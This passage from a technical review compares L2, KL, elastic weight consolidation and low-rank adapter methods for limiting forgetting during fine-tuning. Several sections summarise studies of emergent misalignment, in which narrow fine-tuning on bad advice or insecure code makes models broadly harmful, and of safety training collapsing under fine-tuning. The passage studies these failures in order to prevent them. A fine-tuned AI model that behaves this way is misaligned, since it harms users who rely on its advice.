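where ||ΔW|| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A normalised input of width 4,096 has a length of about 64, so a weight change of length 0.1 moves the activation by at most 6.4, whatever the prompt. Later layers can enlarge the change, and the bound for a deep network soon becomes too loose to be useful. KL gives no such bound at all.

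The L2 penalty adds little computation. Li and colleagues found that it added less than 1 per cent to the operations in each training step of an image classifier, whereas KL requires running the reference model on every batch. The L2 penalty mainly requires memory for a second copy of the weights. LoRA doesn't need this copy, because the adapter's contribution starts at zero and ordinary weight decay on the adapter already pulls the model towards the reference model.

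### Results with L2-SP

Li and colleagues compared their L2-SP penalty with ordinary weight decay on classifiers pre-trained on large sets of object or scene images. They chose the strength of each by cross-validation. After fine-tuning, they reattached the original final layer and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on its original task.

| New task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Loss on old task, weight decay | Loss on old task, L2-SP |
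|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |

L2-SP improved both columns of interest, which a penalty on change is not guaranteed to do. Part of the gap may be due to harm done by weight decay, but this can't be checked because the table has no column for training without a penalty.

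The activations also changed less. For each unit, Li and colleagues calculated how well its original activation predicted its activation after fine-tuning on dog breeds. With L2-SP, the share of variance explained was close to 1 in the early layers and about 0.6 in the deepest. With weight decay, important changes already appeared in the early layers, and the share was quite low in the deepest.

Results for language models mostly concern performance on the new task. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on eight language-understanding tasks. RecAdam beat ordinary fine-tuning on seven, and its average score over all eight was 1.1 per cent higher. Its penalty fades during training until only the task loss remains, so these results are weak evidence of how well a lasting penalty preserves old abilities.

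Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that L2-SP's main weakness is using one coefficient for all layers. A large coefficient prevents the model from fitting the new data, and a small one barely restrains it. Their variant checks each layer at every step and applies the pull only if the task gradient points back towards the starting weights. At the default strength, the layer then cannot move further from θ0 than it already was. They report consistent gains from adding the method to LoRA and other adapters on eight common-sense tasks, using Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

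*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) includes an L1 baseline, which penalises the sum of the absolute weight changes with a coefficient of 0.000001. An L1 penalty can leave many weights exactly at their starting values. In Li and colleagues' experiments it did worse than the squared penalty, apparently because gradient descent handles the sudden change of slope at θ0 badly.

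### When the nearest solution is the wrong one

If several weight settings fit the new data equally well, an L2 penalty favours the one nearest to θ0. This helps only if that setting also preserves the behaviour the developer cares about, and research on emergent misalignment suggests it may not.

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) compared models that had become harmful in general with models that gave harmful answers only in the domain of the training data. They produced the narrow models by adding a KL term to the training loss. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the broadly misaligned solution required a weight change with a smaller norm and was more stable. After a little further training without the KL term, the narrow misalignment became general.

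A small example shows how the broad solution can be closer to the initial weights than the narrow one. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is measured by a score, which is a weighted sum of two features. The first feature is 2 on all requests for advice, and the second is 1 on medical questions and 0 elsewhere. Both weights start at zero, and training on bad medical advice requires a score of 1 on medical questions. To compute KL, we treat the score as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1.

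| Solution | Weights (shared, medical) | Score on other questions | Squared distance | KL on medical questions | KL on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The narrow solution has five times the squared distance because it cannot use the stronger, shared feature. A higher L2 coefficient reduces bad advice on all questions, but the score on other questions remains 80 per cent of the score on medical ones. KL measured on medical questions does not distinguish the two solutions either, so the penalty has to be on KL measured on the other questions to favour the narrow solution.

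The example also suggests why the narrow solution might not last. If the training data still reward a higher score, each gradient step changes the weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Every increase in the score on medical questions then brings an increase four-fifths as large on other questions, unless something prevents it.

Kaczér and colleagues computed a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data itself. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, the penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.75 to 1.58 per cent, and harmful answers to medical questions from 51.73 to 35.77 per cent. Misaligned answers fell by a much larger proportion than harmful medical ones, whereas in the two-feature example both scores would shrink by the same proportion. This may be because they counted only answers beyond a fixed threshold, so a modest shift could remove most of the milder cases.

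Ordinary training may favour nearby solutions without any penalty. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that in diagonal linear networks, a simplified model that theorists can solve exactly, training that barely changes the network's features finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one narrow fine-tuning task towards other solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the data as well and was better aligned in general. A lasting constraint may not be enough either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in selected internal features. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training even though the penalty was still in force.

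The evidence against L2 is indirect because it comes from the size of the weight changes, not from a test of the penalty. But it is enough to show that a small weight distance is not a sign that the model has learned only the narrow task.

### How robust is emergent misalignment?

The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the phenomenon is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including rank-1 adapters, but describes its cause as unsettled. It also cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

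Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and tested it on eight harmless questions. Risky advice produced misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and in the rank-1 runs the model stayed aligned even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, further risky training made the realigned model misaligned again.

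Response length therefore explains much of the apparent cure, while the original misalignment appeared before training included any safe data. Rao and colleagues conclude more broadly that both the misalignment and its apparent cure are highly sensitive to superficial features of the data, which their experiments support for one base model and mainly one dataset. They also failed to reproduce an earlier report that a sudden turn in the adapter's weights coincides with the onset of misalignment, so the path of the weights was no better a warning sign than their distance from initialisation.

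The format of the training data affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewriting bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Rates also varied widely with the data in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, where the same 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 4.01 per cent of general questions after training on insecure code and 26.25 per cent after training on bad security advice. When they rescored some of the answers with a stronger judge, the rates changed but the ranking of the defences stayed the same.

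These findings give more reason to doubt particular rates and explanations than to doubt that the effect exists. They also suggest that the gap between the broad and narrow solutions depends on the training data. In the two-feature example, reducing the shared feature from 2 to 0.5 cuts the carry-over to other questions from 80 to 20 per cent. The nearest solution then has a squared distance of 0.8, close to the narrow solution's 1. A developer cannot tell from the weight distance which case applies, but can test the model on questions outside the training domain.

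## Elastic weight consolidation: a local approximation to KL, and where it breaks

EWC replaces the single coefficient of the L2 penalty with one for each weight, scaled by how strongly that weight affects the outputs on an earlier task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty from Bayesian statistics. It also approximates KL, and viewing it that way makes it easier to see when it fails.

### From a posterior to a penalty

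Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and now has to learn task B from data D_B. The posterior p(θ | data) is the probability of each weight setting given the data. By Bayes' rule,

ln p(θ | D_A, D_B) = ln p(D_B | θ) + ln p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The term ln p(D_B | θ) is minus the loss on task B. Everything the network learned from task A is in ln p(θ | D_A), which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces this posterior with a bell curve centred on θ0, the weights that training on A produced. The posterior peaks there, so its slope is zero and the leading term is quadratic:

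−ln p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ · ΔᵀHΔ + constant, with Δ = θ − θ0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ0. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the remaining steps. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is approximately N_A · F plus a term for the prior, where N_A is the number of examples and F is the Fisher matrix. EWC drops the prior term and the off-diagonal entries of F, and replaces N_A with an adjustable coefficient λ. The new objective is

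loss on B + (λ/2) · sum over all weights of Fi · (θi − θ0,i)².

The derivation from KL is shorter. To second order, forward KL on task A's inputs is ½ · ΔᵀFΔ, so the EWC penalty would be λ times that KL if it used the full matrix F. This derivation does not require θ0 to be the best weights for task A, because KL is always at its minimum where the two models coincide. A developer can therefore apply EWC to a chat model without knowing which data or loss produced it.

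The Bayesian derivation also gives a value for λ. Training code usually averages the loss on B over its N_B examples, and dividing the whole objective by N_B to match gives λ = N_A / N_B, which is 1 for two tasks of equal size. The best values in practice are far larger. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best value of 100,000 for a sequence of ten image tasks, even with an accurate Fisher estimate. This suggests that the penalty, with the derived λ, greatly underestimates the damage to task A.

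### Computing the Fisher entries

The developer first chooses inputs that represent the old task. For each input x, the code takes an output y, computes the gradient of ln π0(y | x) for every weight, squares it and averages the squares:

Fi = average of ( ∂ ln π0(y | x) / ∂θi )².

A weight that does not affect the outputs on any of the chosen inputs gets Fi = 0, so it can move freely even if it affects the outputs on other inputs.

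Computing the true Fisher requires inputs but no labels, because y comes from the model's own output distribution. The empirical Fisher uses the dataset's labels instead. In a paper on optimisation, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019) advised against the empirical Fisher on theoretical and experimental grounds. Van de Ven (2025) writes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that their advice seems not to have reached researchers who use EWC.

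A yes-or-no question shows the difference. Let z be the model's log-odds for "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), and let p be 0.99. The gradient of ln π0 with respect to z is 0.01 if y is "yes" and −0.99 if y is "no". Then

true Fisher: 0.99 · 0.01² + 0.01 · 0.99² = 0.0099,

empirical Fisher, if the label is always "yes": 0.01² = 0.0001.

As a model's predictions approach the labels, the true and empirical Fisher both approach zero, but the empirical Fisher shrinks much faster. It is 99 times too small at p = 0.99 and 999 times too small at p = 0.999. This weakens the usual defence of the empirical Fisher, which van de Ven attributes to Chaudhry and colleagues, that the two should behave alike in a well-trained model because its predictions are close to the labels.

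A larger λ can make up for a Fisher that is too small everywhere, but not for one that is too small only in some places. If one example in the dataset has the label "no", its squared gradient is 0.98, as much as 9,801 examples labelled "yes" combined. Wiest (2026) explains in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that the full empirical Fisher penalises the squared change in each old example's loss, since a weight change Δ alters that loss, to first order, by the product of Δ and the example's gradient. Examples that the model fits well have tiny gradients, so they barely affect the penalty, even though later training can still make the model forget them.

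Many implementations also sum the gradients of a batch before squaring, because PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the average of their squares is 1, but the square of their sum is 0. Van de Ven compared these versions on a small image classifier that learned five tasks of two classes each. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 runs, with the best λ for each version.

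| Fisher estimate | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled label per example | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical, batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

Van de Ven recommends computing the exact Fisher on a subset of the data. The exact and empirical versions differ by 1.6 points, which is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, so the evidence for preferring the exact version is suggestive. The benefit of using EWC at all is clear. On an easier digit benchmark, all versions reached about 99 per cent, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Zheng and colleagues also found that the best λ was much larger for the empirical Fisher, at 10 million against 100,000 for the exact one. A λ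 taken from another paper is therefore of little use unless the Fisher is computed the same way.

Computing the Fisher exactly for a language model would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The practical way to estimate the true Fisher is to sample answers from the reference model. Reusing the running average of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep takes less compute. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that this did slightly better than the Fisher in three continual-learning setups, and that both clearly beat a penalty with equal coefficients. The relative sizes of the entries may matter more than their accuracy. In these setups, the experimenters always gave the network a label for the current task, because earlier work had found EWC weak without one. A language model in ordinary use receives no such label.

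### More than one earlier task

When training on a third task, a developer can add a second penalty or combine the two penalties into one. Huszár shows that keeping a separate penalty anchored at each task's final weights counts the oldest task twice.

Suppose a weight θ serves tasks A, B and C, with losses ½ · θ², ½ · (θ − 1)² and ½ · (θ − 2)², each with a Fisher value of 1. Training on all three together gives θ = 1. Training on them in sequence with λ = 1 gives θ = 0 after task A and 0.5 after task B. If training on task C then uses separate penalties anchored at 0 and 0.5, the weight ends at 0.83, too close to the optimum for A. The anchor at 0.5 already reflects the pull towards 0, and the penalty anchored at 0 applies that pull again.

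Huszár's correction keeps one penalty, anchored at the latest weights, and adds up the Fisher values. In the example, this penalty has a coefficient of 2 and an anchor of 0.5, and the weight ends at exactly 1. The corrected version's storage needs don't grow as tasks accumulate. Developers may overlook the error in the original because tuning λ separately for each task can partly hide it. The same choice arises when fine-tuning a language model that has already had instruction tuning and safety training.

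### From Atari games to language models

In the original EWC paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a single network on ten Atari games, returning to each several times. They capped the score for each game at 1, roughly human level. With plain gradient descent, the total across all ten games stayed below 1, while with EWC the network learned several games. The network also had some game-specific parameters and short-term memories for replay, so EWC was not the only protection against forgetting.

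*Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas, 2025) describes training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model on Lithuanian web text, with EWC applied to all the weights to preserve its knowledge in English. The researchers did not have Google's training data, so they computed an empirical Fisher on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. They tried six values of λ, from 0 to 10¹².

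Without the EWC penalty, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell sharply and was often below the starting level even in Lithuanian. EWC reduced the English losses on all seven benchmarks and improved the Lithuanian results on five. The model kept its skill at school mathematics, which the web text did not cover, only when λ was above about a million. At λ = 10¹², the model barely changed.

EWC with a Fisher computed from exam questions helped on other kinds of test, which is encouraging, but the experiment does not establish that the Fisher was responsible. Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with a uniform L2 penalty or any other method, and a general restraint on the weights might account for much of the benefit. MMLU, the source of the exam questions, was also one of the seven benchmarks.

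Full-parameter EWC needs memory for the reference weights and for a Fisher entry per weight. Zheng and colleagues reduce the cost by training a low-rank adapter. Their penalty applies to the change in the full weight matrix, BA, rather than to the factors:

(λ/2) · sum over all entries of Fij · ((BA)ij)².

Using separate Fisher values for B and A can make the penalty far too small. Suppose one entry of W changes by b · a, with b = 0 and a = 1 at the start. While b is 0, the output does not depend on a, so a has a Fisher value of 0. If training moves the pair to b = 0.5 and a = 10, the entry has changed by 5, but a penalty based on the starting values counts only the change of 0.5 in b, so the squared change it uses is a hundredth of the real one. In a sequence of ten image tasks, final accuracy was 83.0 per cent without a penalty, 86.4 with separate Fishers and 87.9 with a Fisher for the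 product.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two language models on sequences of four text-classification tasks in three orders. With their method, T5-large averaged 76.4 per cent, against 75.0 with O-LoRA, which makes each task's update orthogonal to earlier ones. Llama 3.2 1B scored 63.1 against 60.0. The gains are modest, and the comparison does not include an adapter without any protection.

The procedure starts with a Fisher of zero unless the developer supplies one, so the penalty is inactive on the first task and later protects only what the model learned during the sequence. To protect the abilities the reference model already had, a developer has to compute a Fisher on that model first, as Šliogeris and colleagues did.

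### Weights that move together

Because EWC keeps only the diagonal of F, changing the units of a weight doesn't affect the penalty, but rotating the coordinates does. Keeping only the diagonal also means the penalty adds up each weight's effect as if the others were fixed, which can seriously underestimate their combined effect when many weights push the output in the same direction.

If a model's output is the sum of 1,000 weights plus normal noise of variance 1, every entry of the Fisher matrix F is 1. If each weight rises by 0.01, the output rises by 10 and the KL is ½ · 10² = 50 nats, but the diagonal penalty with λ = 1 is only ½ · 1,000 · 0.01² = 0.05. If half the weights rise by 0.01 and half fall by 0.01, the output does not change and the KL is zero, but the diagonal penalty is still 0.05. The penalty and the KL agree on average only when the signs of the changes are random.

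The signs of the weight changes in fine-tuning are not random, because each gradient step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In this example, a task that required a higher output would raise all 1,000 weights together. Underestimates of this kind may be one reason the best λ is so large. Raising λ corrects for coordinated changes but also blocks harmless ones in which the weights compensate for each other.

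The full Fisher matrix is too large to store, since a model with 2 billion weights would need 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps a single direction in weight space instead of the diagonal, on the grounds that the Fisher matrix of a diffusion model is close to rank 1. In the example with 1,000 weights, the Fisher matrix has rank 1, so this approximation would be exact. The Fisher matrix of a language model that answers many kinds of question is unlikely to be close to rank 1.

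### Steps too long for a quadratic

Even with the full Fisher matrix, the quadratic estimate of KL is accurate only near θ0. In the yes-or-no example, where the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, the estimate is too low by a growing amount as the model moves away from θ0.

| New probability of "yes" | Quadratic estimate | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
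| 0.01 | 0.42 | 4.50 |

When a model is confident, small changes in the log-odds barely alter its probabilities, so the Fisher value is low. Large changes can still reverse the answer. For example, a well-trained model is nearly certain to refuse harmful requests, so EWC gives little protection to the weights that produce the refusal.

The Fisher matrix also changes as the weights move. Zheng and colleagues tracked it across their image tasks and found that the accumulated matrix became less and less similar to the one first computed for each early task. The ranking of the weights by importance changed much less. Recomputing the Fisher matrix with old data kept it more stable, but EWC is attractive partly because it lets developers discard that data.

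### The curvature argument

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same quadratic in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* to explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. If safe behaviour depends on only a few directions among billions, a random update should barely move the weights along them. They argue that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still steer training into those directions.

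Their theory describes an idealised form of training, with infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ0 and K its matrix of second derivatives. After training time t,

θ(t) − θ0 = −t · g + (t²/2) · Kg + terms of order t³ and higher.

Springer and colleagues assume that the Fisher matrix for safe behaviour has a few large eigenvalues and that the rest are near zero. They also assume that g is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, which are those with large eigenvalues, but that Kg is not, a property they call curvature coupling. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows as t², and since KL depends on the square of that movement, the damage grows as t⁴.

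A model with two weights, u and s, shows how fine-tuning can change a weight whose gradient starts at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −u + u · s, and safe behaviour depends only on s, with a Fisher value of 100. Training starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is (−1, 0). As u grows, so does the gradient for s, and after training time t, s has moved by about −t²/2. The KL on safe behaviour is 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1, sixteen times as much (0.02) at t = 0.2, and 0.81 at t = 0.5.

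This objection is strong against methods that check the gradient once and remove its sensitive part, but weaker against EWC, which pulls s back throughout training. Adding an EWC penalty with λ = 1 to the example reduces the KL at t = 0.5 from 0.81 to about 0.001. EWC would fail here if the sensitive directions turned as the weights moved, or if each direction combined many weights and the penalty kept only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Springer and colleagues extend their proof to directions that turn slowly, but did not test EWC.

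The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³ from the predicted damage, and for small t that error is larger than the damage, so the bound guarantees nothing. The example shows only that damage can grow as t⁴. Springer and colleagues also never measured curvature coupling in a real model, which they say would take too much computation, so their assumptions do not show that the damage is inevitable in practice.

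Their experiments address the other parts of the theory. They estimated Fisher matrices for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B from 100 safe answers and found a few large eigenvalues followed by a steep fall. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because a matrix averaged from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, compressed each update with a random projection, and calculated its ΔᵀFΔ. A separate model rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

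With full fine-tuning, Llama's rating rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after training on school mathematics, to 3.65 after bad medical advice and to 4.51 after openly harmful examples. The Fisher-weighted size of the update was generally larger for data that did more damage. One exception was a set of ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected for its harmful effect. It raised the rating to 3.70, but its Fisher-weighted update was not unusually large. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between the Fisher-weighted size of the update and the damage.

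These results support the idea that damage depends on movement in sensitive directions, but they do not show how the weights came to move that way. The measure uses only the total update, so it is the same whether the gradient pointed in those directions from the start or curvature bent the path toward them later. For bad medical advice, the first explanation seems at least as likely as the second.

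A developer who trains with EWC can check the approximation by running the reference and fine-tuned models on a few hundred old-task prompts and comparing the measured forward KL with the penalty, ½ · sum of Fi · (θi − θ0,i)². If the measured KL is much higher, the weights have either moved together in ways the separate Fi terms miss or moved too far for a local approximation. A small penalty is then no evidence that the old behaviour has survived.

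## Low-rank adapters: a limit on the form of the update, not on its size

LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in, but not how far the matrix can move. The developer fixes the rank before training, so it doesn't show how much the model has changed, and a LoRA run has no penalty value to check instead.

### How an adapter computes its update

For a weight matrix with m rows, LoRA scales the product of its two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, by α/r before adding it to the frozen weights W0:

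W = W0 + (α/r) · BA.

The adapter multiplies an input x by A, which gives r numbers. B turns those numbers into a vector of length m, and the layer adds α/r times that vector to its usual output. If all r numbers are zero, the layer's output doesn't change.

A starts with random values and B with zeros. Writing G for the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradients of the two factors are

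for B: (α/r) · G · Aᵀ,

for A: (α/r) · Bᵀ · G.

The gradient for A is zero while B is zero, so the first step moves only B.

The constant α does not limit the size of the update, because B and A can grow to compensate for a small α. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) proves that a developer can move α into B and A, adjust their learning rates to match, and get the same updates throughout training. In practice α mostly affects how fast an adapter learns. If α stays fixed while r grows, the scaling factor α/r shrinks, so *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) proposes α/√r instead. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) recommends setting α to 2r, which keeps α/r at 2. In its tests at rank 256, an α of 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate.

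### Rank and size

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The update adds c · (a · x) · b to the layer's output, where c sets the update's size. Suppose a and b have length 1 and the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. For the input x = a, the mean moves by c, so the KL is c²/2. The update has rank 1 for every non-zero c, but the KL is 0.005 nats at c = 0.1, 50 at c = 10 and 5,000 at c = 100.

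Adding 0.0001 to every diagonal entry of a matrix of width 4,096 moves the output for an input of length 1 by only 0.0001, and the KL is 0.000000005 nats. But the change has rank 4,096, so no ordinary adapter can express it, even though the rank limit allows the enormous change described earlier.

A single direction can also affect a model's behaviour on every subject. If a · x is roughly the same for all inputs, the adapter adds nearly the same vector to the activations at every token, much as researchers do when they steer a model with a persona direction.

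Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied forgetting in a simplified attention model that treats tokens as interacting particles. Their analysis suggests a sharp transition from remembering to forgetting as the norm of the low-rank update grows, and a second transition that depends on the number of layers.

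### Many pairs of factors for one update

For any invertible matrix G with r rows and r columns,

(BG) · (G⁻¹A) = BA.

Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A therefore does not change the model, just as with the query and key matrices of an attention head. But training can proceed differently when it starts from a different pair, as it can in the two-weight model.

The KL, the rank and the L2 distance from W0 depend only on the product BA, so they are the same for every pair of factors with that product, but a penalty on the factors can differ between pairs. In the simplest case, A and B are single numbers, α/r is 1 and the task requires BA = 2.

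| A | B | Decay on both, A² + B² | Decay on B alone, B² |
|---|---|---|---|
| √2 | √2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1,000,000 | 0.000004 |

When the update AB is 2, weight decay on both factors gives a penalty of at least 4, because A² + B² = (A − B)² + 2AB. Decay on B alone can give a penalty close to zero for the same update, because A can grow as B shrinks. This is the clearest case of rescaling that lowers a penalty without changing the update. An ordinary L2-to-initialisation penalty prevents it by counting the growth in A as well.

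Ordinary training is not known to exploit this loophole. Developers who use weight decay normally apply it to both factors. Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues note in *Balanced LoRA* (2026) that without decay, gradient descent with very small steps preserves the balance between the factors, which here means that A² − B² stays constant. With decay of strength λ on B alone, A² − B² grows at a rate of 2λB², so the factors drift towards the loophole, but more slowly as B shrinks.

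Suppose the task holds the product at 2 and plain gradient descent starts from (√2, √2), with a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. B falls only from 1.41 to about 1.35 in the first 10,000 steps. Reaching A = 1,000 would take roughly six quadrillion steps.

Most real runs use Adam, which follows a different path, so these figures do not carry over to them. Ghosh, Parshakova and Gower (2026), in *PoLoRA*, tracked the factors under their own optimiser, without weight decay, and found that the ratio of B's norm to A's settled near 1. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because their optimiser is designed to give both factors steps of the same size. Castin and colleagues rebalance the factors after every step, without changing their product, to speed up training. This would also prevent one factor from shrinking while the other grows to compensate.

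### What decay on both factors limits

A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the number of non-zero ones is its rank. Their sum is the nuclear norm. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, use a known result that links it to decay on the factors. For any matrix M of rank at most r,

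nuclear norm of M = ½ · the smallest value of ||A||² + ||B||² among all pairs with BA = M.

In the scalar example, this is ½ · 4 = 2. Decay on both factors therefore limits the size of the update, because no rescaling can take the penalty below twice the nuclear norm. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove that the two penalties also lead to the same local minima if the nuclear-norm version has the same rank limit. In an idealised form of gradient descent, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training, provided the factors stay bounded.

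A penalty on the nuclear norm removes an update's weaker directions first, whereas an L2 penalty shrinks them all by the same factor. Suppose the new task needs an update with singular values of 1 and 0.2, and the penalty coefficient is 0.4. In Kobayashi and colleagues' linear example, decay on both factors subtracts 0.4 from each singular value and stops at zero, leaving 0.6 and 0. An L2 penalty on the whole matrix would divide both by 1.4, leaving 0.71 and 0.14. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) reports a matching pattern in GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA, where stronger decay concentrated the updates in fewer directions.

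A developer who wants a true L2-to-initialisation penalty can apply it to the product:

||W − W0||² = (α/r)² · ||BA||².

This takes little computation, because ||BA||² is the sum of the diagonal entries of the r × r matrix (BᵀB) · (AAᵀ). *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) reports that penalising the product gave better image classifiers than weight decay on each factor, though that comparison did not include fine-tuned language models.

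Two details make decay coefficients hard to transfer. First, decoupled decay multiplies each factor by 1 − ηλ at every step, so their product is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)² and shrinks nearly twice as fast as a full matrix would. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects this by multiplying each factor by √(1 − ηλ) instead. Second, a larger scaling α/r lets smaller factors produce the same update. At rank 256, the decay penalty on the factors for the same update is 64 times as large with α = 8 as with α = 512.

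Some recent methods vary the strength of the penalty across the model. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, apply stronger L2 regularisation to adapters in the lower layers, where they locate most of the general knowledge from pre-training. They report better results on new tasks and less forgetting than plain LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) weights the penalty by curvature, much as EWC does, and reports about 4 percentage points less forgetting.

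### Large changes from small adapters

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues report that adapters in only a few layers were enough. Changing each adapted matrix along one direction could therefore make a model harmful on subjects outside its training data.

A lower rank may even make the problem worse. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. In the 32-billion-parameter model, broad misalignment fell steadily as the rank rose, from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent of coherent prose answers. One possible reason is that a rank-1 adapter has little capacity to represent both a bad behaviour and the condition that restricts it to code.

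The lower rate at the highest rank needs caution because it rests on a much smaller share of the answers. Only about 12 per cent were in prose, down from about 80. Two smaller models, including one with 14 billion parameters, showed almost no broad misalignment. Turner and colleagues found broad misalignment in far smaller models, but the training data may explain the difference, since insecure code has generally been a weak trigger in small models.

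LoRA can also damage a model's general ability without any harmful data. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter learned one of five harmless tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, from 1,000 examples. Each had less than 0.5 per cent as many parameters as its model.

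Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 9.3 points for the smallest model and 20.9 for the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at about 47, slightly below the 48 that the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored before fine-tuning. Similarity to the reference answers on the new tasks rose by only 2 to 3 points.

Riemer and colleagues then added a reverse KL penalty, computed on the training data, and mixed in ordinary web text for the model to predict. They call training on this web text approximate replay because it stands in for the original pre-training data, which developers rarely publish. The table gives averages over the four model sizes.

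| KL coefficient | Replay examples per training example | Loss on general benchmarks | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

A weak KL penalty with replay removed more than four-fifths of the loss without reducing the gain. The strongest penalty removed all of the loss but also prevented most of the learning. Every row of the table used the same rank, so low rank did not provide this protection by itself.

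Averages over six benchmarks don't show what the models lost. Some of the decline may come from a change in answering style, because training on headlines can teach a model to answer everything briefly, which could lower its scores on the two benchmarks that test instruction following and programming. Riemer and colleagues also write that LoRA is as prone to overwriting knowledge as full fine-tuning, but their tables include no fully fine-tuned models for comparison.

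With LoRA, a KL penalty doesn't require a second copy of the weights in memory, because the reference model is the same network with the adapter switched off.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

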